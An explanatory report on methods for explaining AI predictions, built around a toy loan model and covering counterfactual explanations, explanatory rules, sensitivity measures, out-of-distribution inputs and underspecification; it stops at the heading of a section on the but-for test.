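# Explaining AI predictions: input changes, unseen inputs and single causes

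## Background: predictions, input features and unseen inputs

A predictive AI model takes in information about a case and returns an output, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or the likely next word of a text. Explaining a prediction means giving a person information about why the model returned that output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops ways of doing this, and its methods provide quite different kinds of information. An explanation may describe how the output would change if the input changed, what the model will do on inputs unlike those in its training data, or which part of the input caused the output.

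Explanations are needed mostly for large models. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) describes models with up to a trillion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can follow all the calculations in such a model, and even its designers can't readily understand what the individual steps mean.

### Models, features and training

A trained model is a function, a rule that assigns an output to every input in the right format, including inputs nobody has tried. A model that accepts a number for income will return an answer for fifty thousand euros and for fifty billion. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the function as f: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of outputs. A feature is one item of the input, such as an applicant's income,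 a pixel of a photograph or a word of a prompt.

To train a model, developers collect examples with known answers, such as past borrowers and whether each of them repaid, and a program adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the answers well on average. The program tries to minimize the expected loss, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ scores how far the model's output f(X) for an input X is from the correct answer Y, and E averages that score over the training distribution. The examples come from this distribution, which determines which inputs occur, how often, and with which answers. Developers then check the model on a test set of examples from the same distribution that they kept out of training. A high test score is therefore evidence about average performance on future cases from that distribution.

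### A loan model

This report uses one invented example throughout. A bank's model takes two input features, income and debt, both in thousands of euros. It rejects a loan application if income is below 30 or debt is above 20. It also rejects every application with an income above 200. Nobody at the bank wanted this last rule, but the incomes in the training data ran from 10 to 150, so training never produced an error that would have corrected it.

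| Applicant | Income | Debt | Output | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | refuse | income below 30; debt above 20 |
| B | 28 | 10 | refuse | income below 30 |
| C | 250 | 5 | refuse | income above 200 |
| Reference | 50 | 5 | approve | none |

The reference applicant is there for comparison. Buijsman notes that philosophers widely take a request for an explanation to have the form "why this rather than that?" A, B and C presumably want to know why the model refused them rather than approving them, as it did the reference applicant. Real credit models usually have more features, and some are too complex for anyone to see their rules directly. The toy model's rules are visible, so readers can check any explanation against them.

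### Inputs unlike the training data

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the inputs in the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Translating new UN documents is an in-distribution task for this system, while translating teenagers' text messages is an OOD task. For the loan model, B's income of 28 is well inside the training range and C's income of 250 is far outside it.

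An input can be OOD even when each of its features is within the range seen in training. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs, for which pictures of foxes and houses are OOD, but so are pictures of dogs from breeds missing from the training set. These missing breeds leave "holes" in the training distribution. Loan data could have holes too, since high incomes and large debts may each be common while no applicant has both. Valdenegro-Toro also separates near OOD inputs, which lie close to the training data, from far ones. Near OOD inputs are harder to detect because they are easy to confuse with familiar inputs.

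Researchers disagree on how much the term covers. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some reserve it for inputs from entirely new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain. C would not count under the narrow definition, since the right answer for C is still either "approve" or "refuse". The broad definition is more useful here, and it matches how researchers build OOD test sets. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses familiar images with noise or rotation added, similar images from a different setting, and images from classes or input regions that training left out. C's income falls in such a region.

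Conditions can also change while the inputs stay familiar. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a cough and cold-like symptoms cause little worry today, but during the COVID-19 pandemic they made people think first of a coronavirus infection. Similarly, borrowers with an income of 50 might default more often in a recession. The loan model would approve the reference applicant as before, but its approvals would be less accurate.

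### Why a good test score leaves the question open

Suppose the bank had a second model, identical to the first except that it lacks the rule about incomes above 200. The two models return opposite answers for C but the same output for every income from 10 to 150. They will therefore get the same score on any test set from that range, however large, and neither the training procedure nor the test gives the bank any reason to prefer one to the other.

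D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different functions with nearly equal test scores. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the same point more generally, noting that training measures error only on in-distribution data, so by definition it does not determine how well a model performs on other data.

An epidemic forecast shows how much the predictions of such functions can differ. In the simplest standard model, each infected person transmits the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference, not β and D separately. A rate of 1.3 with one infectious day gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.35 with twenty infectious days. The two settings fit the first weeks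 equally well, but the first predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 58%. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the starting value given to D determined which of the equally good fits the program returned.

The same team found the effect in large image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the same photographs with the same code, and changed only the seed for the random choices made in training. On the ordinary test set the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pixelation would be expected to lower the average, but the wider spread shows that copies with nearly the same ordinary score could differ much more on pixelated images. A copy's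 ordinary score therefore did not reliably predict its pixelated score. A larger model trained on far more data did better on average, but its standard deviation was still 0.8 points on pixelated images and 1.9 on low-contrast ones, against 0.09 on the ordinary test.

A new camera is a more realistic change than pixelation. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in images of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. The researchers compared two copies' predicted probabilities with how often the disease was actually present. The results for the two copies were nearly indistinguishable on the four cameras in the training data but clearly different on the new one.

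Models with better test scores usually do better on new data as well, a pattern researchers call accuracy-on-the-line, but there are exceptions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits. When few of the training labels were wrong, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy. When many labels were wrong, the relation reversed, but it became positive again if training stopped before the models had completely fitted the wrong labels.

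Averages can also hide exceptions. For a paper at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, Olawale Salaudeen, Marzyeh Ghassemi and their colleagues trained thousands of models on data from one setting and applied them in another. Some of the models that were best at reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at a second hospital, even though their average performance there was high, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. Because the researchers' algorithm searches for patients on whom the usual ranking of models doesn't hold, the result shows that such groups exist and can be large, but it is weaker evidence of how often a hospital would encounter them by chance.

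Some methods signal when an input is unfamiliar to a model (OOD detection), and Valdenegro-Toro gives a simple trial of one. A network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothing, for which it has no correct answer. Its uncertainty separated the two kinds of image well, with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it assigned high confidence to its answers for some of the clothing and low confidence to those for some badly written digits. Valdenegro-Toro regards OOD detection as far from solved. The loan model gives no such signal, so its refusal of C looks just like its refusal of B.

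Testers can look for hidden behaviour by constructing inputs instead of waiting for them to turn up. A group led by Danfeng Yao did this for models that predict whether a hospital patient will die, using "test patients" designed with doctors' guidance. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) reports that the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries. Yao concluded that training on patient data alone leaves dangerous blind spots. A patient whose condition is getting worse is not necessarily an OOD input, so the 66% probably includes errors on familiar cases as well as unfamiliar ones.

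No amount of testing will produce a model that is right on every input. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) observes that a model cannot generalise to data that are nothing like its training data, and that even reasonable kinds of change are hard to handle all at once. We can still ask what the model will do on such inputs, whether or not it will be right.

### Causes of an output and causes in the world

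The bank uses its model to predict whether an applicant would default (fail to repay). B's income of 28 caused the model's refusal. If B did get a loan and later defaulted, the cause might be a lost job or an illness, neither of which is among the model's features. An explanation of the model's output describes the model and may not explain why an applicant defaults.

People easily confuse what is true of a model with what is true of the world. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, discuss a bank whose model uses an applicant's salary, age, capital, open loans and number of pets. A refused applicant learns that they would have got the loan with two pets and a salary £5,000 higher. This is true of the model and, because the bank follows the model, of the bank's decision. But getting two pets does not make anyone more likely to repay. The statement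 is also not a safe guide to action, because changing one feature in real life tends to change others. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job in another city may have to take out a loan to move there.

Medicine offers a starker case. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated hospital patients, so that they knew the true causes of kidney disease in their data, and trained a model to predict the disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. It predicted well. They then applied SHAP, a method of feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to a prediction:

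- Insulin had the strongest association with predicted risk, although in the simulation it does not cause kidney disease at all. Diabetes causes both the disease and the prescription, and the model had no record of diabetes.
- Higher age lowered the predicted risk, although age raises the risk in the simulated population. Age and kidney disease each put people in hospital, so among hospital patients the younger ones were likelier to have the disease.
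- Smoking, a real cause, mattered least. It acts through high blood pressure, which the model already had as a feature.

The model did rely on insulin prescriptions, so none of this was an error about the model. If a patient stopped taking insulin, the model would predict a lower risk, but the patient's health would probably get worse. This gap is expected because the function that best predicts an outcome can differ from the one that describes how its causes produce it. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) set out this distinction for statistics in general.

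### What an explanation could tell the three applicants

Even with the world set aside, and only the model's output to explain, there are three things that A, B and C could learn.

B would be approved with an income of 30, and C with an income of 200. A would need both an income of at least 30 and a debt of no more than 20.

On unseen inputs, the model refuses anyone with an income above 200. Neither A nor B could guess this from their own refusals or from any case in the training data.

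Income caused the refusals of both B and C, though B earns too little and C too much. For A, low income and debt were each enough to cause the refusal, which is a case of overdetermination. An explanation that cites low income would therefore be true, but A would still be refused after a pay rise because of the debt.

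## The case for showing how the output changes with the input

B has an income of 28, and the bank's model refused B's application. If the bank tells B that the model refuses incomes below 30, B can work out the model's output for an income of 25, 29 or 40. The argument for explaining outputs this way comes from the philosophy of science, where many hold that we explain an event by showing how it would have gone differently under other conditions.

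### Woodward's account of explanation

The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known version of this view. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, begins with a textbook formula for the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

Here λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. On an older philosophical view, the calculation explains the field because it derives the field from a law of nature. Woodward instead emphasizes that an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The formula does this because it also gives the field for charges and distances other than the actual ones. Doubling the charge would double the field, and doubling the distance would halve it. The formula has no term for the wire's metal, because copper and iron would give the same field.

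Some true answers to such questions explain nothing. A fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and brings a storm. If the reading had stayed high, there would probably have been no storm, but the reading does not explain the storm. Woodward therefore considers only changes that come from an intervention. An intervention on a variable X is the sole source of the change in X, affects the outcome Y only through X (if at all), and is uncorrelated with Y's other causes. Turning the barometer's dial by hand meets these conditions and does not prevent storms. A natural process can also count as an intervention, so the account does not depend on what people can manipulate.

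The rule in an explanation must also be invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions. Woodward's example of a rule that fails this test is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes." Even when the rule is true, putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime. Many rules pass the test without being laws of nature, so the account also covers the social sciences, which have few laws.

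In the 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward turned these ideas into a definition. To explain why Y has the value y, we need a general rule G that links changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. Together they explain Y's value, at least minimally, if:

1. the rule and the statements about X and Y are true, or approximately true;
2. according to G, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x;
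3. for at least one other value of X, G correctly gives the value that Y would take, and that value differs from y.

### A version for AI models

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, adapts the definition to AI. Suppose a model b receives the input X₁ and returns the output b(X₁). A rule G explains this output if:

- G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε, and
- for at least one other input X₂, G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε, where b(X₂) ≠ b(X₁).

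The number ε is the largest error we accept. We call a rule that meets both conditions an explanatory rule. For B, one such rule is "with a debt of 10, the model refuses incomes below 30 and approves incomes of 30 or more". It gives the right output for B's actual income of 28 and for an income of 30. It is wrong for incomes above 200, but the definition requires only one correct case with a different output. A rule's scope is the range of inputs over which it holds, and this rule's scope ends at an income of 200.

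Woodward's conditions are easier to meet for a model than for a storm. The bank can intervene on B's income without changing anything else by entering 30 instead of 28, leaving the debt at 10 and running the model again.

The relevant causes are those of the model's output. Buijsman illustrates this with a flagpole and its shadow. The height of the pole explains the length of the shadow, not the other way around. But if a program calculates the height from the shadow and the angle of the sun, the length of the shadow explains the program's output.

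The definition asks for a rule, even though a single comparison would be easier to find, because a comparison alone may explain little. Buijsman considers a baseball that breaks a window. One explanation is that a slower ball would have left the window intact. A fuller one is that glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed, and this ball was above that speed. Buijsman thinks the comparison explains something only because it suggests that glass has a breaking speed. It is equally true that the window would have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, since stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it arrived, but anyone who doesn't think of gravity will learn almost nothing from that comparison.

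A rule needs a contrast to explain a classifier's predictions. A list of every picture that a classifier labels as a robin would match its outputs, but we could not learn from the list what sets those pictures apart. If a child asks why a bird is a robin, we mention its distinctive red breast, which implies that we would call a bird without one something else.

Some existing tools almost meet the definition. One is LORE, a program that explains single outputs with rules. In Buijsman's example, LORE reports that a model refuses a loan to a clerk under 26 who has no car and an income of 800. It then lists changes that would lead to approval, such as an income above 900 or being an employer. This doesn't show what the model would do at an income of 850, because the rule covers only refusals, the listed change covers only incomes above 900, and no single rule connects them. The gap is minor for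 someone with access to the model, who could try 850 and then narrow down the threshold. But the applicant usually has no such access, and might wait for a raise of 100 when 20 would have been enough.

X sometimes has to stand for several features at once. A's refusal was overdetermined, so a rule that explains it must mention both income and debt. The rule is that the model refuses if income is below 30 or debt is above 20, and approves at an income of 30 and a debt of 20. Woodward's 1997 paper discusses only general patterns, partly because overdetermination makes particular events harder to explain.

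### What makes an explanation deeper

A complete table of inputs and outputs would satisfy the minimum conditions without error, but for most models it would be useless to a reader. Philosophers therefore also ask what makes one explanation better, or "deeper", than another. Buijsman's general view is that a deeper explanation answers more what-if questions, and that several properties of a rule contribute to this.

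Some explanations are better because they are more abstract. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet object. "It pecked because the object was scarlet" is true, but "because the object was red" is better, since it also tells us that the pigeon would peck at a crimson object. One description is more abstract than another if the second implies the first but the first doesn't imply the second. "Red" is more abstract than "scarlet" because everything scarlet is red, but not everything red is scarlet. In the same way, C learns more from "your income is above 200" than from "your income is 250".

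An explanation can be too abstract. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when it gets food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to its brain. We could call all of these "stimulating", and "it pecked because it met something stimulating" would be correct in every case. But it is a worse explanation, because food and tickling had nothing to do with this peck. Buijsman therefore also requires the description to be specific, so that it leaves out alternatives that are irrelevant to the case. The bank would break this requirement if it told C that the model refuses anyone whose income is below 30 or above 200 or whose debt is above 20. That is the model's complete rule for refusals, but only the part about incomes above 200 applies to C.

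A rival theory of explanation has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes Michael Strevens's account, which starts from all the physical influences on an event and removes every detail that wasn't needed for the event to happen. For a broken window, this removes the facts that affected only the pattern of the cracks. But we could keep removing details until the cause was "a rock or a sonic boom", which is enough to break a window but doesn't explain any particular break. Strevens excludes such combinations by requiring the causes to be physically similar. The two accounts solve the problem differently, but under both, a list of unrelated alternatives is a poor explanation.

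For image models, abstraction means describing pictures in terms other than pixels. One classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. The explanation "because these particular pixels are yellow" is probably too narrow, and Buijsman prefers "because the picture is mostly yellow". Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) build a method on this idea in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. They note that a single pixel may contribute very little to an output while a pattern across many pixels contributes a lot, so they use pictures that people have already annotated with features such as a curved beak or red wing feathers. An algorithm tests which of these features remain associated with the classifier's output after accounting for the others. It then sorts the features into causes of the output, those that only share a hidden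 cause with the output, and those it cannot classify from the data. The method can name only features that the annotators recorded.

Breadth and accuracy also make an explanation deeper. Buijsman takes these two criteria from *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018), which illustrates them with two medical examples. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and Mary, who has it, went bungee-jumping. "The gene causes risk-taking" is a better basis for explaining her jump than "the gene causes bungee-jumping". The first rule is broader because it holds in more circumstances. The second fails wherever bungee-jumping is unavailable or too expensive.

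The other example compares "high cholesterol causes heart disease" with "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease". Both statements apply to the same patients, because in the example only the low-density kind is harmful. The second is better because it specifies when the effect occurs. Blanchard and colleagues call this virtue "guidance", and it corresponds roughly to Buijsman's "accuracy". B's rule has more guidance if the bank adds that an income of 30 is enough only when debt is at most 20.

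Buijsman extends breadth to rules that hold for more than one model. Researchers found that an image classifier recognised a tench, a fish that anglers prize, by the fingers of the person holding it. A rule that could explain this is that models often rely on an irrelevant feature if it occurs with the right answer in the training data. Unlike a rule about fingers and tench, this rule also explains why a hiring system might reject women for engineering jobs. Accuracy can then be measured by averaging the squared difference between G's answer and each model's output over all the models and inputs that G should cover. Buijsman leaves open how to decide which models are relevant.

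Counting what-if questions may not justify all of this. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a patient with a blocked artery in the lung (a pulmonary embolism). Pregnancy can cause this, but only by causing a blood clot, and clots have other causes. "Clots cause embolisms" is therefore broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms". But neither rule can be used to answer more what-if questions than the other, since one covers what would have happened without the clot and the other what would have happened without the pregnancy. If breadth is a virtue here, it needs a separate justification, such as showing that the outcome did not depend on the details of the situation.

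People seem to prefer causal claims that hold across circumstances. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, asked 182 participants to imagine themselves as scientists on another planet. In one story, lizard-like animals that ate a certain plant were about 40 percentage points more likely to get sore antennas. Participants then saw separate results for animals that drank salty water and animals that drank fresh water. The plant had about the same effect in both groups in the stable version, while in the unstable version the effect was more than 80 points with salty water and almost nothing with fresh water, so the average was still about 40. When the effect was unstable, participants agreed less that the plant causes sore antennas.

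A further experiment with 393 participants tested whether people were simply objecting that the claim was false for half the animals. It varied the share of animals for which the effect held between 30% and 70%. Agreement was again lower for unstable effects, and the share made no reliable difference. A third experiment, about folate and bone density, provided evidence that people also regard stable relationships as better guides to action.

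In the loan model, the effect of income is unstable in this sense. Raising a low income to 30 leads to approval if debt is at most 20 but has no effect if debt is higher. The experiments suggest that people would find "low income causes refusals" less satisfactory once they knew this. But the experiments measured which claims people endorse and did not test whether a stable rule helps people predict a model's output.

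### The case for a single altered input

A bank may be unable to find a short rule for its model, or unwilling to publish one. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose that it tell each applicant about a change to the input that would have produced a different output, which they call a counterfactual explanation. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered a loan if their income had been £45,000. In general, the model returned the score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and it would have returned p′ if those values had been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else the same. Ideally the change is the smallest one that gives the desired result.

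Wachter and colleagues start from the idea that an affected person might want to understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time. None of these requires a description of the model's internal workings, and they doubt that most people could use one, since working memory holds only around seven items. A counterfactual explanation takes one sentence and lets a company keep its algorithm secret, which removes one of the main commercial objections to explaining decisions. In a 2025 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice referred to this kind of information, about how a variation in personal data would have changed a result.

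These explanations can also reveal errors in the data. Suppose B actually earns 31 and someone at the bank typed 28. From the statement "you would have been approved with an income of 30", B can see that the typing error decided the case. C's explanation, "you would have been approved with an income of 200", is absurd as advice, since nobody would take a pay cut of 50 to get a loan, but it gives C good grounds for a complaint and would probably alert the bank to a rule that nobody there wanted.

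Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a single counterfactual explanation can be too narrow, since it may describe a change the person cannot make when a different change would also have worked. They suggest offering several different explanations and considering which features the person can change.

### The objection that altered cases explain little

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that no number of altered inputs is enough to explain a prediction without a general rule. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and tells him that he would have got it with an income of $35,000. His income may have no effect on the model's output until it reaches $35,000. Or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The explanation is true in both cases, so Mr Jones can't tell from it which kind of model the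 bank uses. It also omits how much each feature matters, the shape of its effect and how the features interact. They add that no physicist would offer a few altered cases as an explanation and stop looking for the equation.

Wachter and colleagues adapt their proposal from a condition in the theory of knowledge, that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. White and d'Avila Garcez find no argument for why a condition on knowledge should determine what counts as an explanation.

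The loan model shows how an altered case can mislead. B learns that a higher income would have led to approval and might conclude that more income always helps, which is false above 200. C learns that a lower income would have led to approval and might conclude that less income always helps, which is false below 30. Both explanations are correct, and the rule "approve from 30 to 200 if debt is at most 20" explains both. Buijsman accepts that people often guess a suitable rule from the context, especially for loans, but the guess may be wrong. Buijsman also cites user studies to support giving rules, although their results on prediction are mixed.

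One reply is that counterfactual explanations are incomplete on purpose. Wachter and colleagues want to give the least information that could change a decision, and B can act on the number 30 without knowing anything else about the model. White and d'Avila Garcez concede that a reasonably accurate equation may be too complicated for most users. They think a bar chart of the most important features and a few altered cases might be enough for a bank customer.

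Their own method, CLEAR, provides both kinds of information. It makes many altered versions of an input, runs the model on them and fits an equation to the results. It then compares the equation's answers with the model's outputs for selected altered inputs. In one example, a network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. When the person's marital status was changed to "married", the network returned 0.57 and the equation gave 0.61, an error of 0.04.

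Altered cases have an advantage over rules, because anyone who can run the model can check one by running it once, and the answer is exact. A rule covers many inputs, and for a complicated model it will be wrong about some of them. In a later overview, Buijsman agrees that counterfactual explanations correctly identify the smallest change, given a way of measuring size. The objection therefore shows that one altered case does not let a person understand a model, but it is not a reason to avoid using one to contest a decision or plan a new application. When a short rule exists, as in the loan model, there is little reason to withhold it, since it is hardly longer than the altered case and lets a person answer far more questions.

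### Measuring how the model responds

Finding either a rule or an altered case requires measuring input sensitivity, which is how much and in which direction the output changes when the input changes. Several tools do this, and they can give very different impressions of the same model. To apply them to the loan model, we can write its output as f(income, debt), with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

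**The gradient.** The gradient consists of one slope for each feature:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ)

Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. For neural networks, a computer can calculate all the slopes in one pass, even with millions of features. But B's gradient is (0, 0), because the model also refuses applicants whose income or debt differs very slightly from B's. Yet raising B's income by 2 would change the result: f(30, 10) − f(28, 10) = 1. A, C and the reference applicant also have a gradient of zero, so the gradient does not distinguish between the four.

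Many models calculate a smooth score before they make a decision, and gradients are more informative for these models. Suppose the bank's model gave applicants with B's debt the score s = 1/(1 + e^−(income − 30)), with income in thousands of euros, and approved scores of at least 0.5. At B's income of 28, the score would be about 0.12 and the slope about 0.105 per thousand euros. Using that slope to estimate the score at 30 gives 0.33, a refusal, but the actual score is 0.5, an approval. The slope is correct at 28, but the estimate is too low because the slope gets steeper between 28 and 30.

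Fitting a straight line over a wider range does not remove the difficulty, because the slope depends on the range chosen. A line fitted to the loan model's outputs is flat for incomes from 27 to 29 but rises for incomes from 26 to 34. Wachter and colleagues found that such simple local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even when it is the only variable.

**The curve for one applicant.** Instead of a slope, we can plot the model's output over a whole range of values for one feature, keeping the applicant's other features fixed. For applicant i and income t, the curve is:

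cᵢ(t) = f(t, debtᵢ)

B's curve is 0 for incomes below 30, 1 from 30 to 200, and 0 above 200. It is an explanatory rule in graphical form and can be used to answer any what-if question about B's income. C and the reference applicant have the same curve because their debts are also at most 20, so the curve shows that B and C were refused for incomes on opposite sides of the approved range. The upper limit appears only if the plot includes incomes above 200. A plot that stopped at 150, where the training data end, would look as if the model approved every income from 30 upwards.

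A's curve is 0 everywhere because A's debt leads to refusal at any income. The curve is also 0 everywhere if we vary A's debt and keep the income at 25. A reader of both plots might think that neither feature matters, though both do. We would have to vary income and debt together to find the approvals.

**Partial dependence.** With thousands of applicants there are thousands of curves, and a common way to summarise them is to take their average:

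PD(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(t, debtᵢ)

At an income of 40, the model would refuse A, whose debt is 25, and approve B, whose debt is 10. The average for these two is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, which is a poor answer to give either of them because it describes neither. It does correctly give the share of this group that the model would approve if everyone had an income of 40, which might be useful to a bank planning its lending. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) reproduces a plot that avoids the problem by showing the individual curves as well as the average. The plot shows how a model's ratings of wines change with acidity, with one colour for wines high in alcohol, another for wines low in alcohol, and black for the average. If the two colours follow different patterns, the reader can see that the average hides a difference between the two groups.

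Buijsman does not count partial dependence plots as explanations in themselves. A plot may strongly suggest a rule, and if that rule is accurate enough, the reader has an explanation. But a plot may also suggest no rule or the wrong one.

**Variance-based indices.** A different kind of summary gives each feature a single number for the whole population. If Y is the output for a randomly chosen applicant, the first-order index of feature j is:

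Sⱼ = Var(E[Y | Xⱼ]) / Var(Y)

The numerator measures how much the average output varies between applicants with different values of feature j. A second number, the total index, adds the effects that the feature has in combination with others:

Tⱼ = E[Var(Y | all features except Xⱼ)] / Var(Y)

Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 10 to 150 and debts from 0 to 40, independently of each other. Six in seven applicants then have an income of at least 30, and half have a debt of at most 20, so the model approves three in seven. The indices come out as follows:

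| Feature | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Debt | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Debt is six times as important as income by the first-order index. This is right for the population, because far more applicants fail on debt than on income, but it is misleading for applicant B, whose debt is well within the limit and who fails only on income.

The indices also depend on who applies. If incomes ran from 10 to 50 instead, half the applicants would fail on income, and each feature would have a first-order index of one third, even though the model would be the same. Neither calculation reflects the rule about incomes above 200, because neither population contains such incomes. If income and debt were correlated, the indices would no longer divide the variance neatly between them.

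**The nearest counterfactual input.** To give B a counterfactual explanation, a program has to search for an altered input that leads to approval and is as close as possible to B's. Wachter and colleagues express the search as:

arg min over x′ of max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, x′ the altered one and y′ the output we want. The first term penalizes missing that output, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. It starts from several random points, and if these lead to different solutions, the person can receive more than one.

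Searches of this kind usually follow the gradient of a smooth score. The loan model's output is flat, so its gradient would not show which way to search. With only two features, though, the nearest approved inputs are easy to find by inspection.

White and d'Avila Garcez give a more general form that covers many later methods. It seeks the smallest change δ, by a chosen measure, for which the model gives x + δ a different output. Optional constraints require x + δ to be a plausible input and δ to be a change the person could make. These constraints can alter the answer. If the bank accepts only incomes that occurred in the training data, C's nearest approved income changes from 200 to 150. Whether explanations should use inputs outside that range is a separate dispute.

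The choice of distance can matter even more. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average predicted grade. For one black student with a low prediction, three ways of measuring distance gave these results:

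| | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual input | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Without any adjustment, a one-point change in grade average counts the same as a one-point change in exam score, so the search raised the grade average to 5.3, well above the usual maximum of 4. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each absolute difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of its values from their median. This method tends to change only a few features.

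All three results change the student's race, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on it. But a result that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction didn't depend on it. The searches for white students left race unchanged even though the same network was using it, because a counterfactual explanation reports only some of the features an output depends on.

The choice of distance makes no difference for the loan model, because each applicant has only one shortest way to approval. It would matter for a model that approves applicants if their income minus twice their debt is at least 20. B's figure is 28 − 20 = 8, so B needs either 12 more in income or 6 less in debt. The change in debt is smaller in thousands of euros, but incomes vary more than debts. Among the four applicants in the table, the median absolute deviation is 12.5 for income and 2.5 for debt,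 so the recommended distance is 12/12.5 = 0.96 for the change in income and 6/2.5 = 2.4 for the change in debt. With the same model, a bank that used this distance would tell B to earn more, while a bank that counted in euros would tell B to pay off debt.

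## The case for naming the feature that caused the output

The bank could skip rules and altered cases and tell B, "We refused you because of your income." This is true, and B can understand it immediately. It doesn't give the threshold or the model's output for any other income, so B learns less from it than from an explanatory rule. But people who favour single-cause explanations think someone in B's position wants this information first.

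### Why people ask for a cause

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they rarely expect the complete cause. They select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number and treat those as the explanation. Miller also found that probabilities and statistical patterns satisfy people less than causes do. For example, "The bank turns down most applicants like you" would be a poor answer to B, even if it were true.

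These findings concern what people look for in an explanation, and people can be satisfied with a bad one. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, therefore distinguishes feeling that you understand something from actually understanding it. Someone may like an explanation because it is familiar or because it suggests a plan. But Baron argues that to understand why something happened, a person must correctly believe that some particular thing caused it. Philosophers generally accept this condition, though they disagree about what else understanding requires. If this condition is right, an explanation that gives B no true belief about a cause cannot make B understand the refusal, however useful it is in other ways.

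A counterfactual explanation may leave the cause unclear. Baron quotes a review by Verma and colleagues, who complain that such explanations don't tell people which feature was "the principal reason for the original decision". In the alternative loan model, which requires income minus twice the debt to be at least 20, the bank's way of measuring distance determines whether B hears about income or debt. B might reasonably assume that the feature the explanation mentions was the main problem, but the choice of distance isn't evidence of that.

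Causes also matter to anyone who wants to contest a decision. An applicant who suspects that a model refused them because of their race needs to know whether race was a cause, which advice about raising their income does not tell them. Knowing the cause can also help developers find faults. The image classifier that recognised a tench by the fingers holding it was often right, so its accuracy gave little reason for suspicion, but knowing that it relied on the fingers makes the fault obvious. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that an explanation which makes no sense may indicate a faulty model.

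### The but-for test

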